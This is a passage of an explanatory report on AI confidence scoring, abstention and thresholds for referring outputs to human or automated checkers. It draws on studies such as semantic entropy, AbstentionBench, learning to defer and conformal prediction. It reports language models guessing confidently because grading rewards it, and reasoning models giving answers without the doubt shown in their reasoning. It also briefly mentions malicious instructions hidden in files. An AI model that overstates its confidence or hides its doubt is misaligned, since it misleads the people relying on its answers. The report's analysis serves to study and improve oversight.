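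He concludes that an organisation can't rely on a fixed threshold when the quality of the evidence varies, but his figures are less alarming. With fewer frames, the same threshold still gave an error rate of about 9%, though coverage fell to 53.7%. A third of the questions were of a type that a single frame can answer, so there was little reason to expect confidence to fall much on those. The main effect of poorer evidence in this test was extra referrals, but this may not hold for other kinds of missing evidence.

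### Agreement among samples and semantic entropy

Software draws each of a language model's tokens at random, so asking the same question several times shows how the probability is spread across answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, but someone who didn't know that could still tell from the three different dates that the model was guessing.

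Counting how many answers match word for word would bring back the problem of wording. Farquhar and colleagues therefore group answers by meaning before measuring how much they disagree. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. The team used ten samples for answers of one sentence.
2. Compare each answer with the first answer in every existing group. A second language model judges whether each of the two implies the other, given the question. If both implications hold, the answer joins the group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
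3. Estimate the probability of each meaning by adding up the probabilities of the answers in its group and rescaling the totals to sum to 1. If token probabilities are unavailable, use each group's share of the samples.
4. Calculate the entropy over the meanings, SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where c runs over the groups.

Suppose that ten samples fall into three meanings, with seven, two and one answers. Using the shares, the semantic entropy is

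SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if each had a different meaning. If the ten answers were all worded differently, an entropy calculated over sentences would also be 2.30, even though seven of them had the same meaning.

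Entropy is not always the best score for deciding whether to accept the most common answer. If ten samples split evenly between two meanings, the entropy is 0.69. If they split seven, two and one among three meanings, the entropy is higher, at 0.80, even though the most common answer has a larger share. Scoring by the share of the largest group would reverse this ranking, and a risk-coverage curve can show which score works better on an organisation's own questions. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. In about 35% of cases, they will not include an answer that the model gives 10% of the time.

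The team tested the method on five sets of questions and six open models. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated over wordings and 0.698 for P(True). A small classifier trained on the models' internal values scored 0.687, and it did worse on types of question missing from its training data. The researchers withheld the reference passages that came with some questions because the models made too few mistakes when given the passages. P(True) improved with model size, so its gap with semantic entropy may be smaller for today's much larger models.

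Grouping answers by meaning can also fail. For a question about when a television service had launched, the algorithm put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, so the entropy was high even though the answers did not conflict.

Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they cover. The researchers split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then generated three new answers to each question and measured how far these agreed with the original claim. This method detected false claims better overall than asking GPT-4 whether each one was likely to be true, but it requires many model runs for a single paragraph.

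### Errors that the model makes consistently

All of these scores come from the same model. If training has left it with a token probability of 0.99 for a wrong answer, nearly every sample will agree, the semantic entropy will be close to zero, and the model may well state a high confidence too. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address systematic errors, such as those learned from false training data. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) stresses that wrong answers need not come from random guessing, since models also reproduce common human misconceptions.

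In another test by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 had to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". There is only one, but in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The disagreement might be enough to get the question referred for confirmation, but the most common answer would still be wrong. Ren and colleagues found robot tasks where the model did not choose the correct option with any of 20 varied prompts, so a score based on agreement gave that option a probability of zero.

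Taking more samples from a model won't reveal errors it makes consistently. The check has to use information from elsewhere, such as a source document, a calculation or a different kind of checker. An organisation can estimate how many consistent errors it accepts by having people verify a random sample of the high-confidence answers.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues give a statistical reason for some false answers. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they predict that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

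A model could still answer "I don't know", but the researchers argue that the usual way of grading discourages this. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, which is never worse than abstaining. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure. Of the ten widely used benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

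Their remedy is to announce a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, while an abstention still earns 0. The expected score of answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. Answering with a probability of 0.8 of being right gives an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should abstain. With a probability of 0.95, the expected score is 0.5. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

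When the target is stated, testers can ask a model the same questions at several values of t and check whether it abstains more as t rises. A company could put such a target in its own prompts, but it would have to measure whether the model follows it. The researchers do not settle whether existing models follow such targets.

The paper shows what the scoring rules reward, but it does not measure how much of the guessing in real models comes from those rules. Other parts of training could also contribute. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to training on human ratings, which can reward a confident tone whether or not the answer is correct.

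### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, some are about things nobody knows, and others leave out necessary information. For example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The researchers counted a response as an abstention if it declined to answer, expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem.

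Models almost always abstained on one set of unknowable questions and almost never on a set of medical questions with missing details. Size made little difference among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

In AbstentionBench, two models trained further to reason step by step abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were based on. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the extra training had raised accuracy. Letting one of the models reason for longer improved its accuracy but left abstention the same or made it worse. The reasoning text often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap, finding signs inside reasoning models that a problem was unsolvable even when they answered it. A score that uses the reasoning text or the model's internal activations might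 therefore detect this doubt, though in AbstentionBench including the reasoning text also flagged more answerable questions.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared copies of Tülu 3 saved after successive stages of training. Training on example answers and human preferences mostly improved abstention, but the last stage, which rewarded answers that software could verify as correct, reduced it. This fits the argument about grading, although the researchers offer that explanation only as a hypothesis.

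A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision. The language model that classified the responses agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The models all date from 2024 and early 2025.

### Wrong answers and abstentions in 2026

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, introduced a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions. This differs from the accepted-case error rate, which is the share of given answers that are wrong. If a model gets 5 questions right and 1 wrong and declines the other 94, its hallucination rate is 1 in 95, or about 1%, but its accepted-case error rate is 1 in 6, or about 17%.

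*Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, by karozieminski, reports that in spring 2026 the rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. By October, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, meaning it declined 96% of the questions it did not answer correctly. The company had revised the test by then, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but models now clearly differ widely in how often they guess. An earlier list from Artificial Analysis ranked the very small MiniCPM5-1B first, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. A low rate is therefore useful only if the model also answers a reasonable number of questions correctly.

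AA-Omniscience tests whether a model declines to answer when it lacks a fact, whereas many AbstentionBench questions are faulty. Low rates on AA-Omniscience therefore don't show that AbstentionBench's findings are out of date.

Developers also publish error rates in system cards, their reports on how a new model was tested. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 shows that up to 5.8% of responses contained incorrect information with web browsing and 10.9% without. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, citing the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 12.1% of a set of difficult multilingual questions incorrectly, the lowest share among the models compared.

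A newer model may abstain less often than its predecessor. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without access to sources. The newer model gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. An organisation that relies on a model's abstentions to trigger referrals should measure them again after every upgrade.

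### Training for calibrated confidence

A training reward can also take the model's stated confidence into account. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, minus the squared difference between this result and the stated confidence q. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The model's average score is highest when its stated confidence q equals p, the probability that its answer is right. The average score is then p². At p = 0.6, stating 0.6 scores 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty scores 0.20. Because p² rises with p, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

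*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares training a model to abstain with using a calibrated score to select which of its answers to accept. Many organisations don't have the access needed to train a model, but they can still use the second approach if they have enough labelled answers.

### When an agent takes many steps

An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. If a task takes 20 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Every step could pass a threshold of 0.95 even though almost one task in five would fail. For a 95% chance of completing the task, each step would need a success rate of about 99.7%.

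The steps in a real task are rarely independent. If an agent misunderstands 1% of tasks from the start and does everything else correctly, all its errors fall in those tasks and the other 99% succeed. An agent can also notice a mistake, for example when a software test fails, and correct it. The organisation therefore needs to measure success over whole tasks instead of multiplying scores for individual steps.

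Whether an agent should ask a person before acting also depends on how much work a mistake would cause. Suppose the agent is 99% sure of an action and asking would take one minute of the person's time. If a mistake would take ten minutes to undo, acting without asking would create an average of 0.1 minutes of work, so asking isn't worthwhile. If the action is an email to a customer and a mistake would cause 1,000 minutes of work, the average is 10 minutes, so asking is worthwhile.

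*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's programming interface were irreversible. The figure is approximate because the company had Claude classify the nearly one million actions, often without seeing the wider system.

### A robot that asks when several actions remain

The KnowNo method of Ren and colleagues gives a robot a rule for when to ask a person for help. In one example, a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model writes four possible actions, and software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each option's letter.

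The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off. If only one option remains, the robot acts on it, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose. For example, if the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.50, the metal bowl 0.40 and the other options 0.10 in total, a cut-off of 0.20 leaves both bowls, and the robot asks which one to use. The person gets a specific question instead of a general warning that the robot is unsure.

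The researchers set the cut-off using conformal prediction, which the next section explains, and 400 example scenarios with known correct actions. For tasks with several steps, they used the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct action at any step. The success target then applies to the whole task, which accounts for small uncertainties that add up across steps.

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences that the instructions only partly described. Over 50 trials with a target success rate of 75%, the robot completed 74% of the tasks and asked for help in 58% of the steps. A simpler rule with the same planning success asked in 72% of the steps. Without help, the robot completed only 38% of the tasks.

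The guarantee covers the choice of action, assuming that the person answers correctly and the text given to the model describes the scene accurately. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot chose correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. With GPT-3.5, a less suitable model, the method still met the target for choosing actions but asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with the model used on the robot.

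### How often agents ask and people check

Anthropic analysed 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The agent stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to request approval before an action. The company acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

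Programming tools can also ask for permission before each action, whatever the agent's confidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests may be harmless, so the company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence that people approve without reading. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary request, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An automatic check would have blocked 89% of these commands.

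The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the automatic check. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant requests lead people to click without thinking. He adds that the automatic check would have missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's claim that the check resists malicious instructions hidden in files or web pages.

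A tool can also ask the user less often. Cursor, the maker of another programming agent, uses an automatic check that tells the agent why it blocked an action, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue. In the company's early data, users were interrupted in only about 7% of chats. That figure doesn't measure how many dangerous actions the check missed. People who see fewer requests may read each one more carefully, especially if the tool asks only about doubtful or irreversible actions.

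## Setting the threshold for a second check

In the last section's example, an agent should ask before sending an email if sending it without asking would, on average, lose more time to mistakes than the question would take. The same comparison gives a threshold for any calibrated confidence score.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a result is correct, E the cost of acting on a wrong result and C the cost of a check. Accepting the result has an expected cost of (1 − p)E. If the checker is always right, referring the case costs C, whatever the model answered. Referral is therefore cheaper when

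(1 − p)E > C, or 1 − p > C/E

The organisation should refer a case when the probability of error exceeds the cost of a check divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs 100 and a check costs 4, the limit is a 4% probability of error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.96. The unit can be euros or minutes, because only the ratio matters.

Chow's rule refers a case for a second check when its probability of error exceeds a set limit. Chow (1957), working on character-reading machines, gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rejection rule and how the error and rejection rates depend on each other. If an organisation lowers its limit from 5% to 4%, the extra cases it refers have an error probability between 4% and 5%, so every 100 extra checks catch four or five errors. Lowering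 the limit further would catch fewer errors per 100 extra checks.

With two possible answers, the more likely one has at most a 50% chance of being wrong. So if the loss from a check is more than half the loss from an error, always making a prediction is better, as Hendrickx and colleagues note.

The rule's outcome depends only on which side of the limit a case falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the limit is 20%, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same action. Good calibration therefore matters most near the limit.

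### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Now suppose that the checker gives a wrong answer in a share e of the cases. Referral costs C for the check plus an average of eE for the checker's own errors, so it pays when

1 − p > C/E + e

Suppose that in the running example an error costs 100, a review costs 4, and the reviewer is wrong on 5% of cases of every kind. Referring a case then lowers the expected cost if its error probability is above 0.04 + 0.05, or 9%, so the confidence threshold is 0.91. The table shows the daily result for the thresholds at the edges of the bands.

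| Cases referred | Number referred | Model errors accepted | Reviewer errors | Total errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 407 | 0 | 407 | 40,700 |
| Score below 0.80 | 600 | 167 | 30 | 197 | 22,100 |
| Score below 0.95 | 1,500 | 59 | 75 | 134 | 19,400 |
| Score below 0.99 | 3,000 | 14 | 150 | 164 | 28,400 |
| All | 10,000 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 90,000 |

Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 adds errors because the model is more accurate than the reviewer on the 1,500 results in that range. The model gets 45 of them wrong, and the reviewer would get 75 wrong. The 30 extra errors cost 3,000, and the extra reviewing time costs 6,000. Having the reviewer decide every case would produce more errors than having no reviewer.

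Referring the whole band from 0.80 to 0.95 is worthwhile, since 12% of its results are wrong, but the error rate falls below the 9% limit partway through the band. Suppose that 400 of its 900 cases score 0.91 or more and that 28 of those are wrong. Accepting these 400 raises total errors from 134 to 142 but saves 1,600 in reviewing, so the total cost falls from 19,400 to 18,600. The threshold with the lowest cost therefore doesn't minimise errors. To do that, the organisation would refer every case scoring below 0.95, because the model is more likely than the reviewer to be wrong on those cases.

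The formula also shows a limit to how much this reviewer can help. If an error cost a million instead of 100, C/E would be almost zero, but e would still be 5%, so results with an error probability below 5% should not go to this reviewer, however costly an error would be. Reducing the errors among those results requires a more accurate checker.

The constant 5% error rate for the reviewer is a simplification, because people probably make more mistakes on cases that are hard for the model. The lowest band would still warrant a second check even if the reviewer erred on 20% of its cases, because the limit would then be 24% and the model is wrong on 40%.

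### Different costs and two thresholds

Costs often vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that depends on the input, and the cost of an error can vary in the same way. With the reviewer from the running example, the limit is 4/20 + 0.05, or 25%, for a payment on which a mistake costs 20, and 5.4% for one on which a mistake costs 1,000. Software can calculate the limit for each payment separately.

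The two kinds of error may also differ in cost. Suppose that blocking a genuine payment costs 20, letting a fraudulent one through costs 200, and a perfect check costs 4. If p is now the probability of fraud, blocking without a check is worthwhile when 20(1 − p) is at most 4, or p is at least 0.80. Letting the payment through without a check is worthwhile when 200p is at most 4, or p is at most 0.02. Payments with p between 0.02 and 0.80 go to the checker. A single confidence threshold of 0.80 would let through a payment with a 15% chance of fraud, because the model is 85% confident that it is genuine. The expected cost would be 30, compared with 4 for a check.

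Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, choose such a pair of thresholds for a fixed number of reviews. If all errors count equally and reviewers are perfect, reviewing a case prevents an average of min(p, 1 − p) errors, where p is the probability of the positive answer, so the best cases to review are those with p closest to 0.5.

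This changes when the organisation measures success by F1, a common score for tasks where positive cases matter most:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is calculated from the number of positives found, false alarms and positives missed, and ignores correct negatives. The cut-off that gives the highest F1 is half that F1 value, so a system whose best F1 is 0.8 should call a case positive when p is at least 0.4. The most useful cases to review are then no longer spread evenly around 0.5.

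In one of Muric and Minton's simulations with 10,000 cases, sending 20% of them to reviewers gave an F1 of about 0.93, and further reviews added less and less. Using scores from their own record-matching system, they estimated that reviewing fewer than 3% of the pairs would give an F1 above 0.985. They didn't have the correct answers for those pairs, so they assumed that the scores were calibrated and that reviewers never made mistakes. The table above shows how much a 5% reviewer error rate can change such an estimate.

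### When a threshold on confidence fails

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule performs badly when the estimated probabilities contain large errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each answer.

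A fraud model might be right in only 80% of the cases it calls fraudulent with a score of 0.93, and in 98% of those it calls genuine with a score of 0.88. A single threshold of 0.91 would accept the less reliable fraud results and send the more reliable genuine results for a second check. Setting a separate threshold for each answer or calibrating the two answers separately would correct this.

A more basic requirement is that higher scores go with higher accuracy. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) states that raising the threshold never lowers the accuracy of accepted results if and only if no band of scores is more accurate than all the results above it taken together. Raising the threshold removes the band between the old and new thresholds, which lowers accuracy only if that band was more accurate than the results that remain. The running example meets this condition, at least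 for its four bands.

Doku tested the condition on film ratings, using the number of earlier ratings as the confidence score. For new users, withholding the least certain 25% of predictions reduced the root-mean-square error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. When the test ratings were later than the training ratings, withholding 10% reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but withholding 25% raised it to 1.035, which was worse than withholding nothing.

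Doku's explanation is that a count of past ratings shows where data are scarce but not where tastes have changed. A user with hundreds of old ratings may have a high score but very different preferences today. Disagreement among five models worked better. The error fell from 1.024 to 1.001, with one small increase along the way.

A score can also pass this test but save little work. Doku examined five confidence bands for a model that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways, and accuracy rose with confidence across all five. But overall accuracy was only 35%, and reaching 93% meant accepting the model's assignment in just 3% of cases.

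### Referring where the checker is better

So far the reviewer has had the same error rate on every kind of case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The model is uncertain about melanomas without pigment, so with an ordinary threshold these cases would go to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model's uncertain answer is the better one.

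Their approach, learning to defer, estimates how well the checker would do on each case. If m is the probability that the checker would be right, referral pays when

m − p > C/E

Suppose a model reads 85% of smudged dates correctly and a reviewer reads 80%. For foreign surnames, the model is right 94% of the time and the reviewer 99%. If a check costs 4 and an error costs 100, the organisation should keep the model's dates and refer the surnames to the reviewer. With a confidence threshold of 0.91, it would instead refer the dates and keep the model's surnames.

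Madras and colleagues prove that when the checker's expected loss is the same for every case, learning to defer reduces to the older rule with that loss added to the cost of referral, as in the 9% calculation above. Learning to defer is therefore worth the extra effort only if the checker's accuracy varies between kinds of cases.

Setting the threshold requires records with three parts: the input, the correct answer and the checker's answer. The correct answer has to come from a source more reliable than the checker, such as a later outcome or a panel of experts. Ordinary review logs are biased because they contain only the cases referred under the current threshold. To learn how reviewers would do on results the model is confident about, an organisation has to send them a random sample of those as well. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, on the assumption that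 their mistakes follow common patterns.

One way to use the records is to train a second model to predict whether the checker will be right, then compare its score with the first model's. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, instead add a "refer" output to the classifier. During training, every case contributes the usual log loss on the correct answer. If the checker was right, the case also contributes a log loss on "refer". At the lowest point of this combined loss, the softmax outputs are

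answer i: ηᵢ / (1 + m)  and  refer: m / (1 + m)

where ηᵢ is the true probability of answer i. If the best answer has a probability of 0.7 and the checker would be right with a probability of 0.9, the outputs are 0.37 and 0.47. "Refer" has the larger output, so the case goes to the checker. Comparing the outputs gives the same decision as comparing 0.7 with 0.9.

Mozannar and Sontag tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs that fifty people had each labelled. They simulated an average labeller, who was right 95.2% of the time overall but only 91.0% of the time on cats. They trained a model on this labeller's answers for about 5,000 photographs to predict where the labeller would err on the rest of the training data. The combined system was right on 96.3% of test photographs, compared with 95.1% when two separate models estimated the confidence of the classifier and the labeller.

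To achieve this improvement, the system sent 48% of the photographs to the person, compared with 21% for the separate models. At the running example's prices, 10,000 photographs would have 120 fewer errors, saving 12,000, but would need about 2,780 more reviews, costing 11,100. The extra reviews would use up almost all the savings. The method can include a charge for each referral, but this test compared only errors.

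Referral can also shift errors from one group of people to another. In a test on offensive tweets, the classifier's false alarm rate was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for others. For the simulated reviewer, the difference was 3 points. Combining the two by comparing their confidence produced a difference of 45 points. An organisation therefore has to measure each group's error rate on the final decisions.

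*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the choice to the information the checker receives. For each checker, its rule finds the source of information, or none, that gives the lowest total of expected error and fees. It then picks the checker with the lowest total. Suppose the reviewer who costs 4 and errs on 5% of cases would err on only 2% after seeing the customer's earlier records, which cost 2 to retrieve. The total falls from 9 to 8, so the records are worth buying. A senior reviewer who costs 10 and errs on 1% has a total of 11 without the records.

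Collecting every source for every training case would be expensive, so Montreuil and colleagues also train on records where some sources are missing. To do this, they relate each option's errors to those of one checker whose answers are always available. For example, if the checker is wrong on 20% of cases, and an option is wrong on 10% of the cases the checker gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, the option's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20%. In their two experiments, training on incomplete records did better than training on fewer complete ones for most of the budgets they compared.

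### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

All these rules require a numerical penalty for an error. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) doubt that anyone could set a meaningful penalty for an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They instead fix the highest acceptable error rate among accepted cases, then accept as many cases as possible within that limit.

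At a threshold of 0.95, the running example has 59 errors in 8,500 accepted cases, a rate of 0.69%. Another set of test cases would give a somewhat different figure, so the organisation needs an upper bound on the true rate. For a 95% bound, it looks for the rate b at which 59 or fewer errors would occur in only 5% of test sets of this size:

Σ (8,500 choose j) bʲ (1 − b)⁸⁵⁰⁰⁻ʲ = 0.05, summing over j from 0 to 59

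The solution is about 0.86%, a rate at which 8,500 cases would contain 73 errors on average. The organisation can then state with 95% confidence that the true error rate among accepted cases is no higher than 0.86%. The threshold passes if the organisation's limit was 1%, but fails if it was 0.8%, even though the observed rate was below that limit.

This calculation assumes that the organisation chose the threshold before looking at the test cases. If it tries many thresholds and keeps the best, one of them may pass by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv search by repeatedly halving the range, which takes at most 14 steps for 10,000 cases, and divide the permitted 5% chance of failure among the steps. Each bound is then allowed a 0.36% chance of failure (5%/14), which raises the bound for 59 errors to about 0.97%, still just within a 1% limit.

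They tried the method on CIFAR-10, using about 5,000 photographs to set thresholds and another 5,000 to test them, with a permitted failure probability of 0.1%. With the error rate limited to 1%, the network accepted 78.6% of the test photographs and misclassified 0.92% of those. With a 5% limit, it accepted 96.0% and misclassified 4.9% of those. The error rate stayed within the limit for all six thresholds they report.

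Geifman and El-Yaniv's method works even if the scores are uncalibrated or rank results poorly. Poor scores reduce coverage, because fewer cases pass, but the bound still holds. It does require the labelled and future cases to be drawn independently from the same distribution. A hundred photographs from one dirty camera provide much less information than a hundred from different cameras, and a change in the inputs invalidates the bound. The bound also applies to the error rate over many cases, so the rate on a single day can still exceed it.

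Strict error limits require a lot of labelled data. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted results is below 0.1%, an organisation needs about 3,000 accepted test cases with no errors.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is the method that set the cut-off for the robot of Ren and colleagues in the previous section. For a classifier, it works as follows:

1. Set aside n labelled cases that the network has not trained on, for example 99.
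2. For each one, calculate s = 1 − (the probability the network gave to the correct answer). If the correct answer received 0.92, s is 0.08.
3. Choose the share of misses to allow, α, for example 10%. Sort the values of s from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 90th. Call this value q.
4. For a new case, keep every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.

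If q is 0.70, the network keeps answers with a probability of 0.30 or more. If two possible answers have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, only the first is kept, and the organisation can accept it. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, both are kept, so the organisation refers the case for a second check. A stricter cut-off can rule out every answer, and those cases also need a check.

The method guarantees that the kept answers include the correct one in at least 90% of cases on average. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its s is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 values. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the network keeps the correct answer. The guarantee holds however bad the network is, but a bad network keeps more answers.

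This assumes exchangeability, which means that any order of the 100 cases was equally likely, so nothing distinguishes the new one in advance. The assumption fails when inputs change over time. Some versions keep adjusting the threshold as new answers arrive, but Doku argues that this cannot fix a score that measures the wrong kind of uncertainty.

The guarantee is an average over all cases, but an organisation usually cares about the ones it accepts. In the running example, the method keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.05, so only one answer remains when the confidence score is above 0.95. Both answers remain in the other 1,500 cases, so all 59 misses are among the 8,500 accepted cases. The error rate is therefore 0.69% for accepted cases, compared with a miss rate of 0.59% for all 10,000.

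The difference between the overall miss rate and the error rate among accepted results grows as coverage falls. Suppose a network with two possible answers leaves a single answer in only 20% of cases, and the overall miss rate is the permitted 10%. Every miss is an accepted error, so half of the accepted results are wrong even though the guarantee holds. The guarantee can also hold overall while failing for a rare kind of case, because such cases contribute little to the average.

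An organisation that wants to limit errors among the results it accepts should therefore test directly whether a threshold meets that limit, as Geifman and El-Yaniv do. Doku describes a broader method called Learn then Test, which chooses the threshold through a series of statistical tests and can control many other measures of error. Conformal prediction is more useful when seeing the remaining possible answers helps the checker, as when the robot asks which of two bowls to use.

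When the result is a number, such as next month's sales, conformal prediction gives an interval. Referring the forecasts with the widest intervals can send accurate ones for checking and miss some with large errors, as Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) warn in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*. They trained a second model to predict, from patterns in the recent data, how large the next error would be compared with others in the same series. The correlation between predicted and actual error ranks was between 0.71 and 0.90 on familiar data, but lower on new collections of data until they retrained the model on some of them.

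### A whole case, a field or an image region

An organisation also has to decide how much of a case to refer. Suppose a model reads 1,000 invoices with ten fields each and is unsure about 2% of the fields, or 200. If the doubtful fields are scattered at random, about 183 invoices contain at least one. Opening an invoice takes a clerk 20 seconds and checking a field takes 10. Checking only the doubtful fields takes about 1.6 hours, compared with 6.1 hours for checking every field on those 183 invoices.

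Referring single fields to a clerk instead of whole invoices saves less if the doubtful fields are concentrated in a few badly scanned invoices. Reading the whole invoice can also reveal mistakes in fields with high confidence scores, for instance when the items don't add up to the total. Referring single fields therefore works best for fields that a clerk can judge without seeing the rest of the invoice.

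The threshold has to be based on the error rate of the complete result that could cause harm. If one wrong field in an invoice means a wrong payment, the small chances of error in each field add up, as they do across an agent's steps. The organisation therefore has to measure the error rate of complete invoices at each field threshold.

In images, a system can refer anything from single pixels to the whole picture for a second check. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) studied a network that labels each pixel of a retinal photograph as blood vessel or background. Maganti measured uncertainty by how much the network's predictions for a pixel varied across six rotated or flipped versions of the photograph. Referring the most uncertain 25% of pixels in every image reduced the error rate among the remaining pixels from 6.4% to 1.3%. Applying a single uncertainty threshold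 to all images referred 13% of the pixels and reduced the error rate to 2.9%.

These two results do not show which rule is better, because the first referred almost twice as many pixels. Referring a fixed share of each image makes the workload predictable, but it wastes checks on easy images and may leave too much of the hard ones unchecked.

Changing the score brought a clearer improvement. Maganti multiplied the uncertainty by a factor that is 1 when the predicted probability is 0.5 and falls to 0 as the probability approaches 0 or 1. At an uncertainty of 0.05, a pixel with a probability of 0.52 then scores 0.048 and one with a probability of 0.92 scores 0.008, so the borderline pixel goes to the checker first. When the uncertainty came from Monte Carlo dropout, this change cut the share of referred pixels from 33% to 11% and the error rate among accepted pixels from 4.8% to 3.4%.

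Nobody reviewed the referred pixels in this study, and Maganti acknowledges that scattered pixels may be impractical for a person to check. Referring the whole image is simpler but gives up all the network's correct labels. A compromise is to group neighbouring doubtful pixels into a region and show it to the reviewer with the surrounding tissue, since a vessel is easier to recognise when its course is visible.

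## Using a second component as the checker

A second component can confirm or correct the results that the threshold marks as doubtful, but it helps only if it is right in cases where the model is wrong.

### Kinds of checker

The easiest checker to add is a second model that receives the same input. If it is a different type of network or has different training data, it can make up for gaps in what the first model learned, though not for a blurred photograph. An ensemble also runs several models, but it uses them to produce a confidence score. A larger model is usually more accurate but also slower and more expensive, so an organisation might run it only on referred cases.

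A different sensor can help when the input is poor. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, gives the example of a vehicle that is uncertain about a road sign and can consult GPS data or alert the driver to take control. Two sensors can still fail for the same reason, such as two cameras behind the same dirty windscreen.

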